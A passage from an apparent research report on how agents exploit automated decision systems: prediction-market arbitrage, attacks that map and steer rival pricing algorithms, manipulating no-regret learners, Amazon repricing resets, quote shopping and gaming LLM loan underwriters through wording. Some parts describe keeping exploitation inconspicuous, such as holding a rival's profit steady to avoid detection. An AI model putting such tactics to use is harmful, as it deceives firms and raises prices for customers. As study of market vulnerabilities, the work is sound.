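An agent that keeps the 400 contracts is betting on the event rather than doing arbitrage. It runs a similar risk if a venue later cancels one of the trades as erroneous. Matching the wrong contracts is just as costly, since one pair that loses on both sides costs 0.98, the profit from 49 correctly matched pairs.

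### What traders have earned

The same trade is possible within one venue. If an election has five candidates and each has a "yes" contract, exactly one contract will pay 1. Anyone who can buy all five for less than 1 in total makes a sure profit.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched Polymarket's records for trades that exploited inconsistent prices. They covered 17,218 yes-or-no questions in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. When one account assembled a set of offsetting contracts within about an hour, they counted the difference between the set's cost and its guaranteed payout as profit. The total was $39.6 million. About $10.6 million came from "yes" and "no" contracts on a single question, and $29 million came from sets covering several possible outcomes, such as rival candidates. Trades between logically related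 markets added only about $95,000. The most successful account made $2.0 million over 4,049 transactions, or about $500 each.

That total probably includes a lot of ordinary betting. A trader might buy "yes" at 0.46, wait 50 minutes, and buy "no" at 0.50 after good news has made it cheaper. This locks in a profit of 0.04, but the trader could have lost money during the wait. The method also allowed sets that omitted unlikely outcomes, any of which might still have happened.

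Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied a much stricter test. They counted complete sets that a trader had assembled within ten minutes, and sets that a trader had bought and converted into other assets within about ten seconds. They left out pairs of "yes" and "no" on a single question, because Polymarket keeps one order book for both and the prices should match automatically. (In a week of data with 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches, which looked like errors in the data feed.)

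For the same 12 months, their total was $291,424, about 1 percent of the $29 million. Their test misses some real arbitrage, such as sets that a trader bought at once but converted later, so the true figure could be higher. But their total is a much closer measure of arbitrage in the strict sense. Across their whole sample of events listed up to the end of 2025, they found $1.12 million. This excludes $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes, which looked more like coordinated transfers than competitive trading.

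The sums are small partly because few contracts are available at the wrong price. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, collected 75 million order-book snapshots during 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. They found only seven usable gaps between the two sides of a single question. Gaps between related questions were more common. A team that wins by at least two points must also win the game, so "the team wins" and "the team does not win by two or more" together always pay at least 1. The researchers found 290 occasions when such a pair cost less than 1.

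The typical gap of this kind during play lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of about 1 percent. In 77 percent of cases, an agent could buy only about 15 pairs on average, for a profit of roughly 15 cents. The study took snapshots about every four to five seconds, so it would have missed many shorter gaps.

Gaps between venues are larger and last longer. Gebele and Matthes compared more than 100,000 events on ten venues and found that about 6 percent had an equivalent or logically related market elsewhere. Even among the most heavily traded of these, prices typically stayed 2 to 4 percent away from where arbitrage would have put them, after trading costs. In a simulation, a trader who always took the best available pair and held it to the end made 1,219 percent in 800 days from 15 trades. However, the simulation used past prices, so it can't show how much the trader's own orders would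 have moved those prices, especially as the stakes grew.

### Betting against outlying bookmakers

Bookmakers set their own odds, so they are more like the decision systems of shops and lenders than an exchange is. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) looked for football odds out of line with those of other bookmakers. They took the average odds across up to 32 bookmakers, converted them to a probability and subtracted 0.05, mainly to allow for the bookmakers' commission. If bookmakers paid an average of 2.00 for each 1 staked on a home win, the implied probability was 0.50, which the adjustment lowered to 0.45. They would then bet with any bookmaker paying more than 1/0.45, or about 2.22.

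This is exploitation rather than arbitrage, because the bettor backs only one result and can lose. It is more like choosing the cheapest of several lenders than buying and reselling a lens. On odds from 479,440 past games, the rule selected 56,435 bets, which returned 3.5 percent. The researchers then built a program to find such bets and had a person place them. About 30 percent of the odds on their screen had already changed on the bookmaker's site.

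Betting real money with the rule made $957.50 on 265 bets over five months. Random betting would have matched the combined results of these bets and 407 practice bets without money about one time in 11, so the real bets are weak evidence by themselves. The evidence that the rule works comes mainly from the simulations.

Although the researchers had broken no rules, several bookmakers restricted their accounts within a few months, checking bets by hand or refusing them, and one capped a stake at $1.25. The researchers then gave up the experiment. A bookmaker takes the other side of every bet, so it loses when a customer wins, whereas an exchange can collect its fee from winners and losers alike.

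### How far language-model agents take part

Ordinary programs probably make most of these trades. Saguillo and colleagues saw "bot-like behaviour" in some of the biggest accounts, and few people could repeatedly catch gaps that close in seconds. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes 79 percent of the money traded on Kalshi's election markets to the 0.2 percent of users with more than 5,000 trades. Only this group made a profit, equal to 1.5 percent of the amount it traded. But no one can tell from a blockchain address or a count of trades whether the software behind an account uses a language model.

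Where researchers know that language models made the trading decisions, the models mostly lost money, and they were not attempting arbitrage. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026, and they lost between 16 and 31 percent. On Polymarket, where they traded for only the last month, they lost 1.1 percent on average. The models bet on their own forecasts and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, far too slowly to exploit a price gap that lasts 16 seconds. Newer models may forecast better, but they would still need a faster way to trade to exploit such gaps.

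*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed about 3,500 accounts in which a language model traded real cryptocurrency for three weeks, in a contest with deliberately high fees. These agents, too, were speculating on prices, and only 16 percent of the accounts finished in profit. Mavrou's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* reports that some users of the open-source agent OpenClaw have claimed profits of up to $12,000 a week, but nobody has verified the claims.

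Language models seem better suited to preparing the trade than to executing it. For example, they can help find logically linked contracts, which requires understanding the contracts' wording. Saguillo and colleagues had a DeepSeek model compare 46,360 pairs of US election markets. An automatic check left 374 candidates, and the researchers then reviewed these by hand and found that only 13 fit their definition. Gebele and Matthes later used language models in several stages and got the false-positive rate below 2 percent.

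A model can also write the trading rules. In September 2026, the US broker Public began letting customers' agents trade on Kalshi. Grigera Naón (2026) explains in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the agent turns a customer's request into fixed rules, which run as ordinary code once the customer approves them. Using fixed rules also avoids the inconsistency between identical runs that Rabanser and colleagues measured. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note the same inconsistency in trading agents.

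### Whether arbitrage removes the gaps

Economists have long defended arbitrage because it corrects prices. When an agent buys all the "yes" contracts at 0.46, only more expensive ones remain, and the same happens with "no" contracts at 0.50. The trade stops being profitable once the two prices plus fees add up to 1. Other traders then get a similar price on either venue, and the arbitrageur's profit is payment for aligning the prices.

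Gebele and colleagues found that the median profit on a Polymarket conversion fell from about $1 in the period up to July 2024 to $0.08 by early 2026. This is consistent with growing competition, though changes in the mix of markets may also have contributed.

But arbitrage needs capital, and Polymarket offers an unusually clear test of how much that matters. It has a tool that lets traders convert "no" contracts on several candidates into cash and "yes" contracts on the others before the result is known. No tool does the reverse. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 price gaps that traders could exploit with the tool and 2,098 in the opposite direction. In an earlier period without the tool, gaps were about equally common in both directions. Arbitrage seems to work much better when traders get their money back immediately.

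Professional trading firms could supply more capital, but most are staying away because of patchy liquidity and legal concerns, according to Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?*

Races for speed also weaken the argument. If ten programs chase a gap worth 15 cents, they earn an average of 1.5 cents each before paying for their equipment, and a program that comes second may complete only one side of the trade. Closing the gap after three seconds instead of 16 helps only the few people who would have traded in between. The competitors can therefore spend more on speed than the correction is worth to anyone else. Gebele and colleagues found that loss-making conversions became more common as typical profits fell. Ten addresses earned about three quarters of the profit from conversions.

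A bookmaker can stop the correction altogether by limiting the accounts of customers who bet on its outlying odds, while still offering those odds to everyone else. It may want to keep the odds as they are, since Kaunitz and colleagues note that bookmakers sometimes offer generous odds deliberately, to attract customers or to balance the bets they have already taken.

The argument that trading closes price gaps is weakest for decision systems with fixed prices. An order on an exchange uses up the offers at the wrong price, but buying a lens for 80 doesn't make the shop's software charge 81 for the next one. GameStop's trade-in credit stayed above its selling price however many consoles the YouTuber brought back, and the gap closed only when the company changed its terms. Losses can prompt a firm to fix such a gap only if it notices them, so an agent that has found one has good reason to keep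 its trades small and inconspicuous.

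## Exploiting pricing algorithms that react to rivals

Many sellers let software change their prices whenever a competitor's price changes. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, cite a 2016 study in which more than a third of sellers on Amazon's marketplace already used pricing algorithms. A seller with such software is less likely to leave an outdated price standing, but its reaction rule gives outsiders some control over what it charges. (Shopping agents with known biases have a similar weakness.)

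### Simple rules

In 2011, two Amazon sellers' algorithms drove the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book, to $23,698,655.93. One seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the other's, while the other seller's software set its price at about 0.998 times the first's. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent. At that rate, a book that starts at $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds.

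Each rule makes sense by itself. Slightly undercutting the only other copy is a good way to sell a book. The more expensive seller may not have had a copy, and may have planned to buy the other seller's if an order came in, with the 27 percent as its margin. But the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, so the prices kept rising. If it had been less than 1, the prices would have fallen until they reached a seller's minimum.

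Rocher and colleagues suggest that a competitor could have profited from the 1.270589 rule by raising its own price to the most that buyers would pay and keeping it there. If that price were 150, the rule would have priced the other copy at about 191, so the competitor's copy would always have been cheaper.

Two Norwegian day traders made money by exploiting a fixed rule in an automated market maker, a program that continuously offers to buy and sell shares. In some thinly traded shares, the program moved its prices by the same amount after every trade, however small.

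Suppose such a program buys at 9.90 and sells at 10.10, and raises both prices by 0.10 whenever someone buys. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 10.10, then makes four more purchases of 10 shares each, at prices rising from 10.20 to 10.50. The program now buys at 10.40. The trader, who has paid 10,514 in total, sells all 1,040 shares for 10,816, a profit of 302. The four small purchases cost 414 but moved the price as far as four purchases of 1,000 shares would have.

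An Oslo court convicted the two traders of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended sentences. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. The traders had found the flaw and placed the trades themselves.

### Mapping a rival's reactions

Rocher and colleagues designed a program that finds and exploits another program's reaction rule without human help. They tested it in simulated markets where two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Prices run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.04. Each round, both firms see the current prices and choose their next ones.

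The rival firm used one of three algorithms from earlier research by Tesauro and Kephart, by Klein, and by Calvano and colleagues. All three use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that builds a table scoring each possible next price for each pair of current prices. Rocher and colleagues trained each algorithm against a copy of itself and then froze the table, so the algorithm always responded to the same pair of prices in the same way.

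The attack has three stages:

1. Map the responses. The attacker tries different prices and records what the rival does next. When it has tried every price from the current pair, it takes the shortest known route to a pair where it still has prices to try.
2. Search the map for the sequence of prices that, repeated forever, gives the highest average profit per round.
3. Steer the rival to the start of that sequence by the shortest route, and then keep repeating it.

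A simpler rival shows why a repeating sequence can be better than a single price. Suppose that all customers buy from the cheaper firm, and that the rival always charges what the attacker charged in the previous round. The attacker starts at 1.00, lowers its price by 0.04 each round until it reaches 0.76, and then returns to 1.00. While its price is falling, it undercuts the rival and makes every sale. It loses sales only in the round when it returns to 1.00, because the rival is then charging 0.76. Over the seven-round cycle, the attacker earns an average of about 0.74 per round and the rival about 0.11. The attacker would lose sales more often if it raised its price sooner, and would have to sell at lower prices if it waited longer.

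The three learning algorithms had more complicated rules, but the attack worked on all of them. The table shows average profits per round, with the rival's profit first in each pair:

| Rival's algorithm | Against a copy of itself | Against the attacker | Attacker maximises joint profit | Attacker keeps rival's profit steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0 and 0.600 | 0.300 each | 0 and 0.600 |
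| Klein | 0.091 and 0.091 | 0 and 0.243 | 0.091 each | 0.062 and 0.186 |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229 and 0.363 | 0.255 each | 0.242 and 0.360 |

The rows can't be compared directly because each algorithm competed in a different kind of market. In the first two markets, all customers buy from the cheaper firm, so a rival stuck at a higher price earns nothing. In the third, some customers still buy from the more expensive firm.

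The attacker's profit did not always come from the rival. Two copies of Tesauro and Kephart's algorithm had competed their prices down almost to cost, so the rival had almost no profit to lose. The attacker's profit of 0.600 came from customers instead. Rocher and colleagues illustrate this with a medicine that costs €1 to supply. The rival's rule keeps its price at €21, the attacker charges €16, and all 100 buyers go to the attacker. They would pay €1 if both firms sold the medicine at cost.

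Mapping took at most 1,753 rounds. That many rounds would take about six days if prices changed every five minutes, or almost five years if they changed once a day. The attacker may also earn less than the rival while trying out prices, although it could do some of this at night, when few people are buying.

A firm whose profits collapse will probably change its algorithm, so Rocher and colleagues let the rival retrain against the attacker, had the attacker map the new rule, and repeated this several times. The attacker profited from Tesauro and Kephart's algorithm in three episodes, after which neither firm earned anything. With the other two algorithms, the attacker could usually recover by mapping the new rule, but both firms' profits tended to decline.

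Retraining is also slow, and switching the algorithm off would be much quicker. Klein's algorithm trained for 10 million rounds, while the attacker needed at most 1,464 to map it. At five minutes a round, 10 million rounds would take 95 years, so a real firm would have to retrain in a simulation and guess how the attacker would behave.

The attacker can make the rival less likely to intervene by raising both firms' profits. It estimates the rival's profit at any pair of prices from its own profit when the prices were swapped, then looks for the price sequence with the highest joint profit. Against Tesauro and Kephart's algorithm, this gave each firm a profit of 0.300, half of what the attacker could have taken for itself. If a rival that loses out would end the attack for good before the attacker's planning period is half over, the attacker earns more by sharing.

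With the other two algorithms, the firms' joint profits were about the same as researchers had already seen when both firms used the rival's algorithm. The attack showed that one firm could bring about this outcome by itself, without the other firm agreeing or even noticing.

An attacker can also try to stay unnoticed by keeping the rival's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level. Against the algorithm by Calvano and colleagues, this reduced the attacker's profit only from 0.363 to 0.360. A firm that watches only its own profits could easily miss such an attack. It would be more likely to notice if it could also estimate its competitor's profits, which would look suspiciously high.

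The attack also worked in markets with two rivals, where the attacker earned between 0.238 and 0.280. But the map grows quickly with the number of firms. With 25 price levels, two firms have 625 possible combinations of prices, three have 15,625 and five have almost 10 million.

These simulations left out much of what makes real markets hard to interpret. Demand never changed, both firms had the same costs, and the rival's rule depended only on the two prices. A real seller might raise its price because stock is running low, and an attacker could mistake the increase for a reaction to the attacker's price. But many commercial pricing rules are simpler than these algorithms and should be easier to map.

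### Exploiting an algorithm that keeps learning

A pricing algorithm doesn't have to be frozen to be predictable. Many learning algorithms come with a guarantee called *no regret*. Regret is the difference between what the algorithm earned and what it would have earned by choosing the best single option every time:

Regret = max over i of Σₜ (rᵢ,ₜ − rₜ)

Here rᵢ,ₜ is what option i would have earned in round t, and rₜ is what the algorithm earned. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

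The guarantee takes the other side's behaviour as given, even though the other side may have chosen that behaviour to influence the algorithm. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019), the other side is an "optimizer" that knows how the learning algorithm works and plans ahead.

Deng and colleagues use the *Stackelberg value* as a benchmark, the most a leader can earn by openly committing to a strategy when a rational follower then chooses its best response. They prove that, under mild conditions, the optimizer can earn at least roughly this much per round against any no-regret learner. Against many common learners, it can sometimes earn more.

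The following game is adapted from their proof. The optimizer chooses Top or Bottom, and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. The learner could be a shop's software choosing between three pricing plans. In each cell, the optimizer's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer does best, earning 2, when it plays Bottom and the follower plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, a rational follower plays Middle, and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom exactly half the time, Right is as good for the follower as Middle, but the optimizer's gains and losses cancel out. Playing Bottom less often doesn't help either, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

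Now suppose that the other side is a learner that always picks the option with the highest total payoff so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The totals that each option would have earned the learner develop as follows:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right, once Left falls behind |
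| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end of game) |

From about round 550, the optimizer plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but it did so badly in the first half that its total doesn't catch up until the game is over. The optimizer earns 2 per round for about 450 rounds, or about 900 in total, compared with 0 against a rational follower.

The learner still has no regret, because no single option would have earned more than its total of 0 over the whole game. It made 50 in the first half, lost 50 before it abandoned Left, and earned nothing after that.

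This learner is a simplified case of a *mean-based* algorithm, which rarely chooses an option whose past total is well below another's. The class includes widely used methods such as multiplicative weights, which gives each option a probability that rises with its past total. These methods switch less abruptly than the learner in the example, but Deng and colleagues prove that the same kind of plan works against all of them.

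The weakness disappears if the learner meets a stricter standard, *no swap regret*. A learner fails this standard if it would have done better by replacing one of its choices with another every time it made that choice. The learner in the example fails because playing Middle in the 450 rounds when it chose Right would have earned it 450 more. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can't get more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner, so such learning is a possible safeguard.

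The optimizer also can't beat the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two options, or if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount. These exceptions give a shop little protection, because its software usually chooses between many prices, and high prices can raise both firms' profits at the customers' expense.

Sellers can also exploit a buyer's algorithm. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) cites an earlier result about a seller who repeatedly auctions an item to a single buyer. If the buyer bids with a particular mean-based algorithm, the seller can take almost all of the gains from trade.

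Assos and colleagues also show how much an optimizer can gain when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Against a version of multiplicative weights that adjusts continuously, the optimizer's total extra profit is at most ln(m)/η, where m is the number of options and η is the learning rate. With 25 options and a learning rate of 0.01, the maximum is about 322 units however long the game lasts, which is negligible per round over a million rounds. Learners that adjust in separate rounds can lose somewhat more.

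The plan in the example has only two phases, but finding the best plan is much harder in other games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that no fast method can always come close to the best possible plan against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This holds even if the optimizer knows all the payoffs and exactly how the learner works.

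The contrast with the frozen rivals comes from how much the attacker has to track. A frozen rival's next price depends only on the current pair of prices, so Rocher and colleagues could search a map of 625 pairs. A mean-based learner's next choice depends on the accumulated totals for all its options, which have far more possible combinations.

The result offers firms only limited protection, because it concerns the hardest games and an attacker can profit without the best plan. For example, an attacker can still aim for the Stackelberg value by playing one fixed strategy, and there are fast methods for finding that strategy.

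A firm can also influence its rival through how fast its own algorithm learns. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) model two algorithms that start with mostly high prices and gradually shift to low ones. In their numerical example, an algorithm shifts twice as fast against a rival that always charges the low price as against one that always charges the high price. A firm that cuts its price quickly therefore makes its rival cut faster too, leaving the firm less time to undercut a rival that still charges the high price.

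In that example, if the rival's learning speed is 1, the firm earns the most with a speed of about 0.91. Prices still fall to the competitive level, but more slowly. However, in markets where a firm gains more by undercutting a high-priced rival than it saves by matching a low-priced one, faster learning is always more profitable.

### Steering rivals on Amazon

Evidence from real markets comes mostly from Amazon, where many sellers can offer the same product. Amazon features one of their offers in the "Buy Box", the part of the page with the main purchase buttons, and a low price greatly improves a seller's chances of being featured. Many sellers pay for repricing tools that adjust their prices automatically. A typical tool slightly undercuts the cheapest competitor until it reaches the seller's minimum price.

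Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses a large e-commerce dataset to measure the effects of repricing tools. Firms that started using them lowered their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent, so customers benefit from the automation at this stage.

When two sellers both use undercutting rules, their prices soon reach the minimum. Companies that make repricing tools have responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow.

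Suppose two sellers undercut each other by 0.10 and neither will go below 12. Both prices fall to about 12 and stay there. Now suppose one seller raises its price to 20 whenever the price reaches 12. The other seller's rule immediately sets its price to 19.90, and both prices fall again in steps of 0.10. The price now averages about 16. The first seller has used its competitor's undercutting rule to raise the competitor's price.

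Musolff finds that when a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent. A 9.67 percent fall followed by an 11.4 percent rise would leave prices roughly where they started, although the two figures come from different groups of products. In Musolff's model, the average price over such a cycle would equal the monopoly price.

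Resetting resembles the version of Rocher and colleagues' attack that raises both firms' profits, because the competitor whose rule the seller exploits may well end up better off, at customers' expense. The method is much cruder, however, since the seller can assume that some competitors will undercut whatever price it sets and does not need to map their responses. Resetting was also still uncommon, as price cycles were relatively rare in Musolff's data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

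According to The Sling, a site that covers competition policy, the companies that sell these tools advertise that their products "avoid price wars" and try to raise a client's price once the client has won the Buy Box.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accuses Amazon itself of a more selective version. It alleges that a secret algorithm called Project Nessie identified products for which it predicted other online stores would follow Amazon's price increases. According to PYMNTS, the FTC says Amazon used Nessie to take more than a billion dollars from American households. If that is right, Amazon profited from its competitors' reaction rules on a far larger scale than in any other case described here. The competitors could have gained too, since they were also charging more.

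Amazon disputes the allegations. In 2023, it said that Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it had scrapped the project years earlier because it didn't work as intended. Both accounts could involve the same tactic, in which a seller raises its price and expects others to follow. This can end a price war, but it can also lead rivals to a higher price than competition would allow, so the important questions are how high the prices went and how long they stayed there.

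No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The FTC sued in September 2023, and a year later a judge let its case proceed but dismissed some of the claims made by states that had joined it. At that point the trial was due to start in October 2026 (Fortune, 2024). It is now scheduled for March 29, 2027, in Seattle, before a judge without a jury (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute between Amazon and the FTC over whether delays in a separate California case should push that date back.

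## Choosing the most favourable lender, insurer or valuation

Lenders and insurers that automate their pricing estimate how risky each applicant is, and their estimates contain errors. An applicant's agent that collects several quotes and accepts the cheapest will tend to pick a firm that has underestimated the risk. The agent can do this without influencing any of the prices, lying on the application or knowing which firm made the mistake.

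### What each extra quote is worth

Suppose the correct premium for a driver is 1,000 dollars, and each insurer's quote differs from it by a random error. The errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 dollars, so about two thirds of quotes fall between 900 and 1,100 dollars.

A single quote is right on average. If the agent gets two independent quotes, they differ by about 113 dollars on average. Their midpoint is right on average, and the lower quote is half the difference below it, or about 56 dollars too low. The lowest of five quotes is about 116 dollars too low on average, and the lowest of ten about 154.

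Each further quote lowers the expected price by less than the one before: the second by 56 dollars, the sixth by about 10 and the tenth by about 5. A person who values the time spent on each quote at 10 dollars should therefore plan on getting six. An agent that gets quotes for 2 cents each would run out of insurers before another quote cost more than it was expected to save.

Each insurer's quotes are right on average across everyone who asks, but customers accept the ones that are too low. An insurer that wins a customer who compared ten quotes has undercharged by 154 dollars on average. This is *adverse selection*, a firm's tendency to win the cases it has priced too favourably because the other side chooses which offers to accept. Every insurer could add 154 dollars to its quotes to compensate, but a customer who asks only one insurer would then overpay by that much on average. The right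 addition depends on how many rivals the customer has asked, which an insurer seldom knows.

Real quotes also differ for reasons other than error. An insurer with lower running costs can charge less and still make a profit, so the spread of quotes in a market is larger than what an agent can gain from errors.

### Varied systems and identical systems

Insurers that buy the same data or use the same language model will often make similar mistakes. Let r be the correlation between any two insurers' errors. Each error then has a shared part, which accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and an individual part, which accounts for the rest. The shared part moves every quote by the same amount, so an agent can't gain from it by choosing between them. The individual part has a standard deviation of 100 × √(1 − r), and the gain from choosing shrinks in the same proportion:

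| Quotes compared | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 40 | 28 | 11 |
| 5 | 116 | 82 | 58 | 23 |
| 10 | 154 | 109 | 77 | 31 |

The correlation has to be very high before comparing quotes stops paying. Even at 0.75, the agent keeps half of the gain.

The effect on yes-or-no decisions can be larger. If each of ten lenders has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a bad risk, and they err independently, an applicant who tries all ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one approval. If all ten use the same system and it gives the same answer each time, the chance stays at 10 percent.

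Identical systems have a different problem, because they share the same flaws. Suppose an agent discovers that mentioning a hobby lowers the premium by 100 dollars for no good reason. If one insurer in ten has this flaw, it will attract unprofitable customers and can see that its results are worse than its rivals'. If all ten have it, the agent can exploit it at every firm, and no insurer's losses stand out. However, a shared supplier can repair all ten systems at once. Insurers with different systems therefore lose a little on many customers, while insurers with identical systems risk large losses if someone finds a flaw before the supplier does.

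Sharing a language model doesn't make two lenders identical. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, gave ten open-weight models loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several text formats, such as a list of fields or an ordinary sentence. The format significantly changed the models' accuracy, and the best format varied with the model and the country. Two lenders could therefore use one model and still make different mistakes. (These were older models, and none of them beat a simple statistical method when given the data in the default format.)

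### Changing the application

An agent can also change the application itself. *Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better decision. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe a school that finds that pupils from homes with many books do better. If the school selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

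Hardt and colleagues model this as a game in which the decision-maker moves first. A lender, for example, publishes its rule, and each applicant then decides whether to change, at some cost, the attributes that the rule uses. The lender wants its decisions to be correct for the applicants' original attributes. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected will make the changes needed for approval if they cost less than 2.

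Suppose the lender wants to approve everyone with a credit score above 600, and applicants will pay to raise their scores by up to 50 points through steps that don't make them more likely to repay. With a cutoff of 600, everyone who started above 550 gets a loan. The lender can correct for this by raising the cutoff to 650, so that only applicants who started above 600 get loans. But creditworthy applicants who started between 600 and 650 then have to pay to raise their scores.

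This solution could fail if agents make it cheaper to raise a score. If raising a score by 100 points costs 1, applicants will raise their scores by up to 200 points, so the lender has to set the cutoff at 800. If only some applicants have agents, no single cutoff works for both groups. A cutoff of 800 rejects creditworthy applicants without agents who start below 750, while a cutoff of 650 approves applicants with agents who start as low as 450.

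Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when each set of attributes has a price, as books do, and changing one set into another costs the difference between their prices. They proved that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard.

Some changes, such as paying off a debt, make an applicant a better risk. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) tested language models as advisers to applicants in five settings, including loans. The models' advice improved applicants' scores and their real qualifications, although the models had no access to the decision rule.

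Lenders often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this is a robust defence, since rules leak and outsiders can learn them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can also harm the lender. Suppose the lender in the example keeps its cutoff of 650 secret, and applicants believe that it is 630. Those who start between 600 and 630 raise their scores only to 630, and those between 630 and 650 do nothing. The applicants' 20-point misjudgement therefore leads the lender to reject every creditworthy applicant who started between 600 and 650.

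Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the lender's error rate the *price of opacity*. They estimated it using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a US lending platform. They treated the platform's risk scores as the correct answers and simulated how applicants would respond. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096.

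This comparison of secrecy and openness applies to a lender that has already raised its cutoff to allow for gaming, so it doesn't show that a lender with an ordinary cutoff should publish it. Ghalme and colleagues also found that the price of opacity can be negative. Shared agents would probably weaken secrecy further, since a company that applies for loans on behalf of thousands of clients can learn from all their results.

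### Changing the lender

An applicant who can't change any attributes can still look for a lender whose rule has a gap. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) models borrowers who know every lender's rule and apply where they will be approved. Each lender sees only the borrowers who choose it and retrains its rule on their outcomes.

Their simplest example shows how retraining can fail. Put in terms of credit, it has two lenders. One approves anyone with a steady income, and the other approves anyone with savings. Borrowers with both will repay. One risky borrower has only an income and borrows from the first lender, while another has only savings and borrows from the second.

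When the first lender retrains, all its customers have an income. The one who defaulted has no savings, so the lender starts to approve people on savings alone. The second lender makes the opposite change, and the two have now swapped rules. The bad risks swap lenders too, and this repeats after every retraining.

The cycle ends if the lenders keep old data. The first lender then has data on both the defaulter without savings and the one without an income, so it learns to require savings and an income. The second lender learns the same, and the bad risks leave the market because nobody will approve them. Shekhtman and Dean prove that lenders who give past data any weight always reach such a state in finite time if some rule can classify every borrower correctly.

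That is a strong condition. In a simulation with five banks and 10,000 applications for bank accounts, the system settled by the seventh round, but the researchers had first removed the cases that a simple classifier got wrong. In real lending, one person may repay a loan while another with the same records does not. Keeping old data would help lenders correct mistakes that recur in a recognisable group, but an agent that collects ten quotes could still gain from their random errors.

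*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) found that faster retraining can lead to an outcome in which gaming by unqualified applicants prevails. The paper models many moderate and strict lenders, along with applicants who can improve their finances or fake their information. If moderate lenders can't detect faking, they can survive only when the share of good applicants is above λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the loss on a bad loan and ρ the profit on a good one. If the loss is five times the profit, that threshold is 83 percent. Below it, all lenders become strict, and good applicants have to pay extra to qualify.

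### How automated underwriters respond to wording

Language models that assess loans respond to features of an application that an agent could adjust. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, comparing pairs of versions that differed in one respect. A formal tone raised the approval rate by 3.3 percentage points in one of Google's Gemma 3 models and 4.4 in another. Signs of English proficiency raised it by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models.

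Arcuschin and colleagues report an effect only if the model seldom mentioned the feature when explaining its decision, so a lender that read the explanations would probably miss the effect. For the remaining models, these two features either had no significant effect or weren't tested. All seven models date from 2025.

An agent would probably gain more by trying several writing styles than by always using the same one. In Priest's study of financial complaints, the systems were slightly more generous when the style suggested an older, college-educated or wealthier writer, but the rates at which they awarded money differed by no more than half a percentage point. Changing the style changed the answer to a much larger share of individual complaints. No style was reliably best, so an agent would have to experiment on each case.

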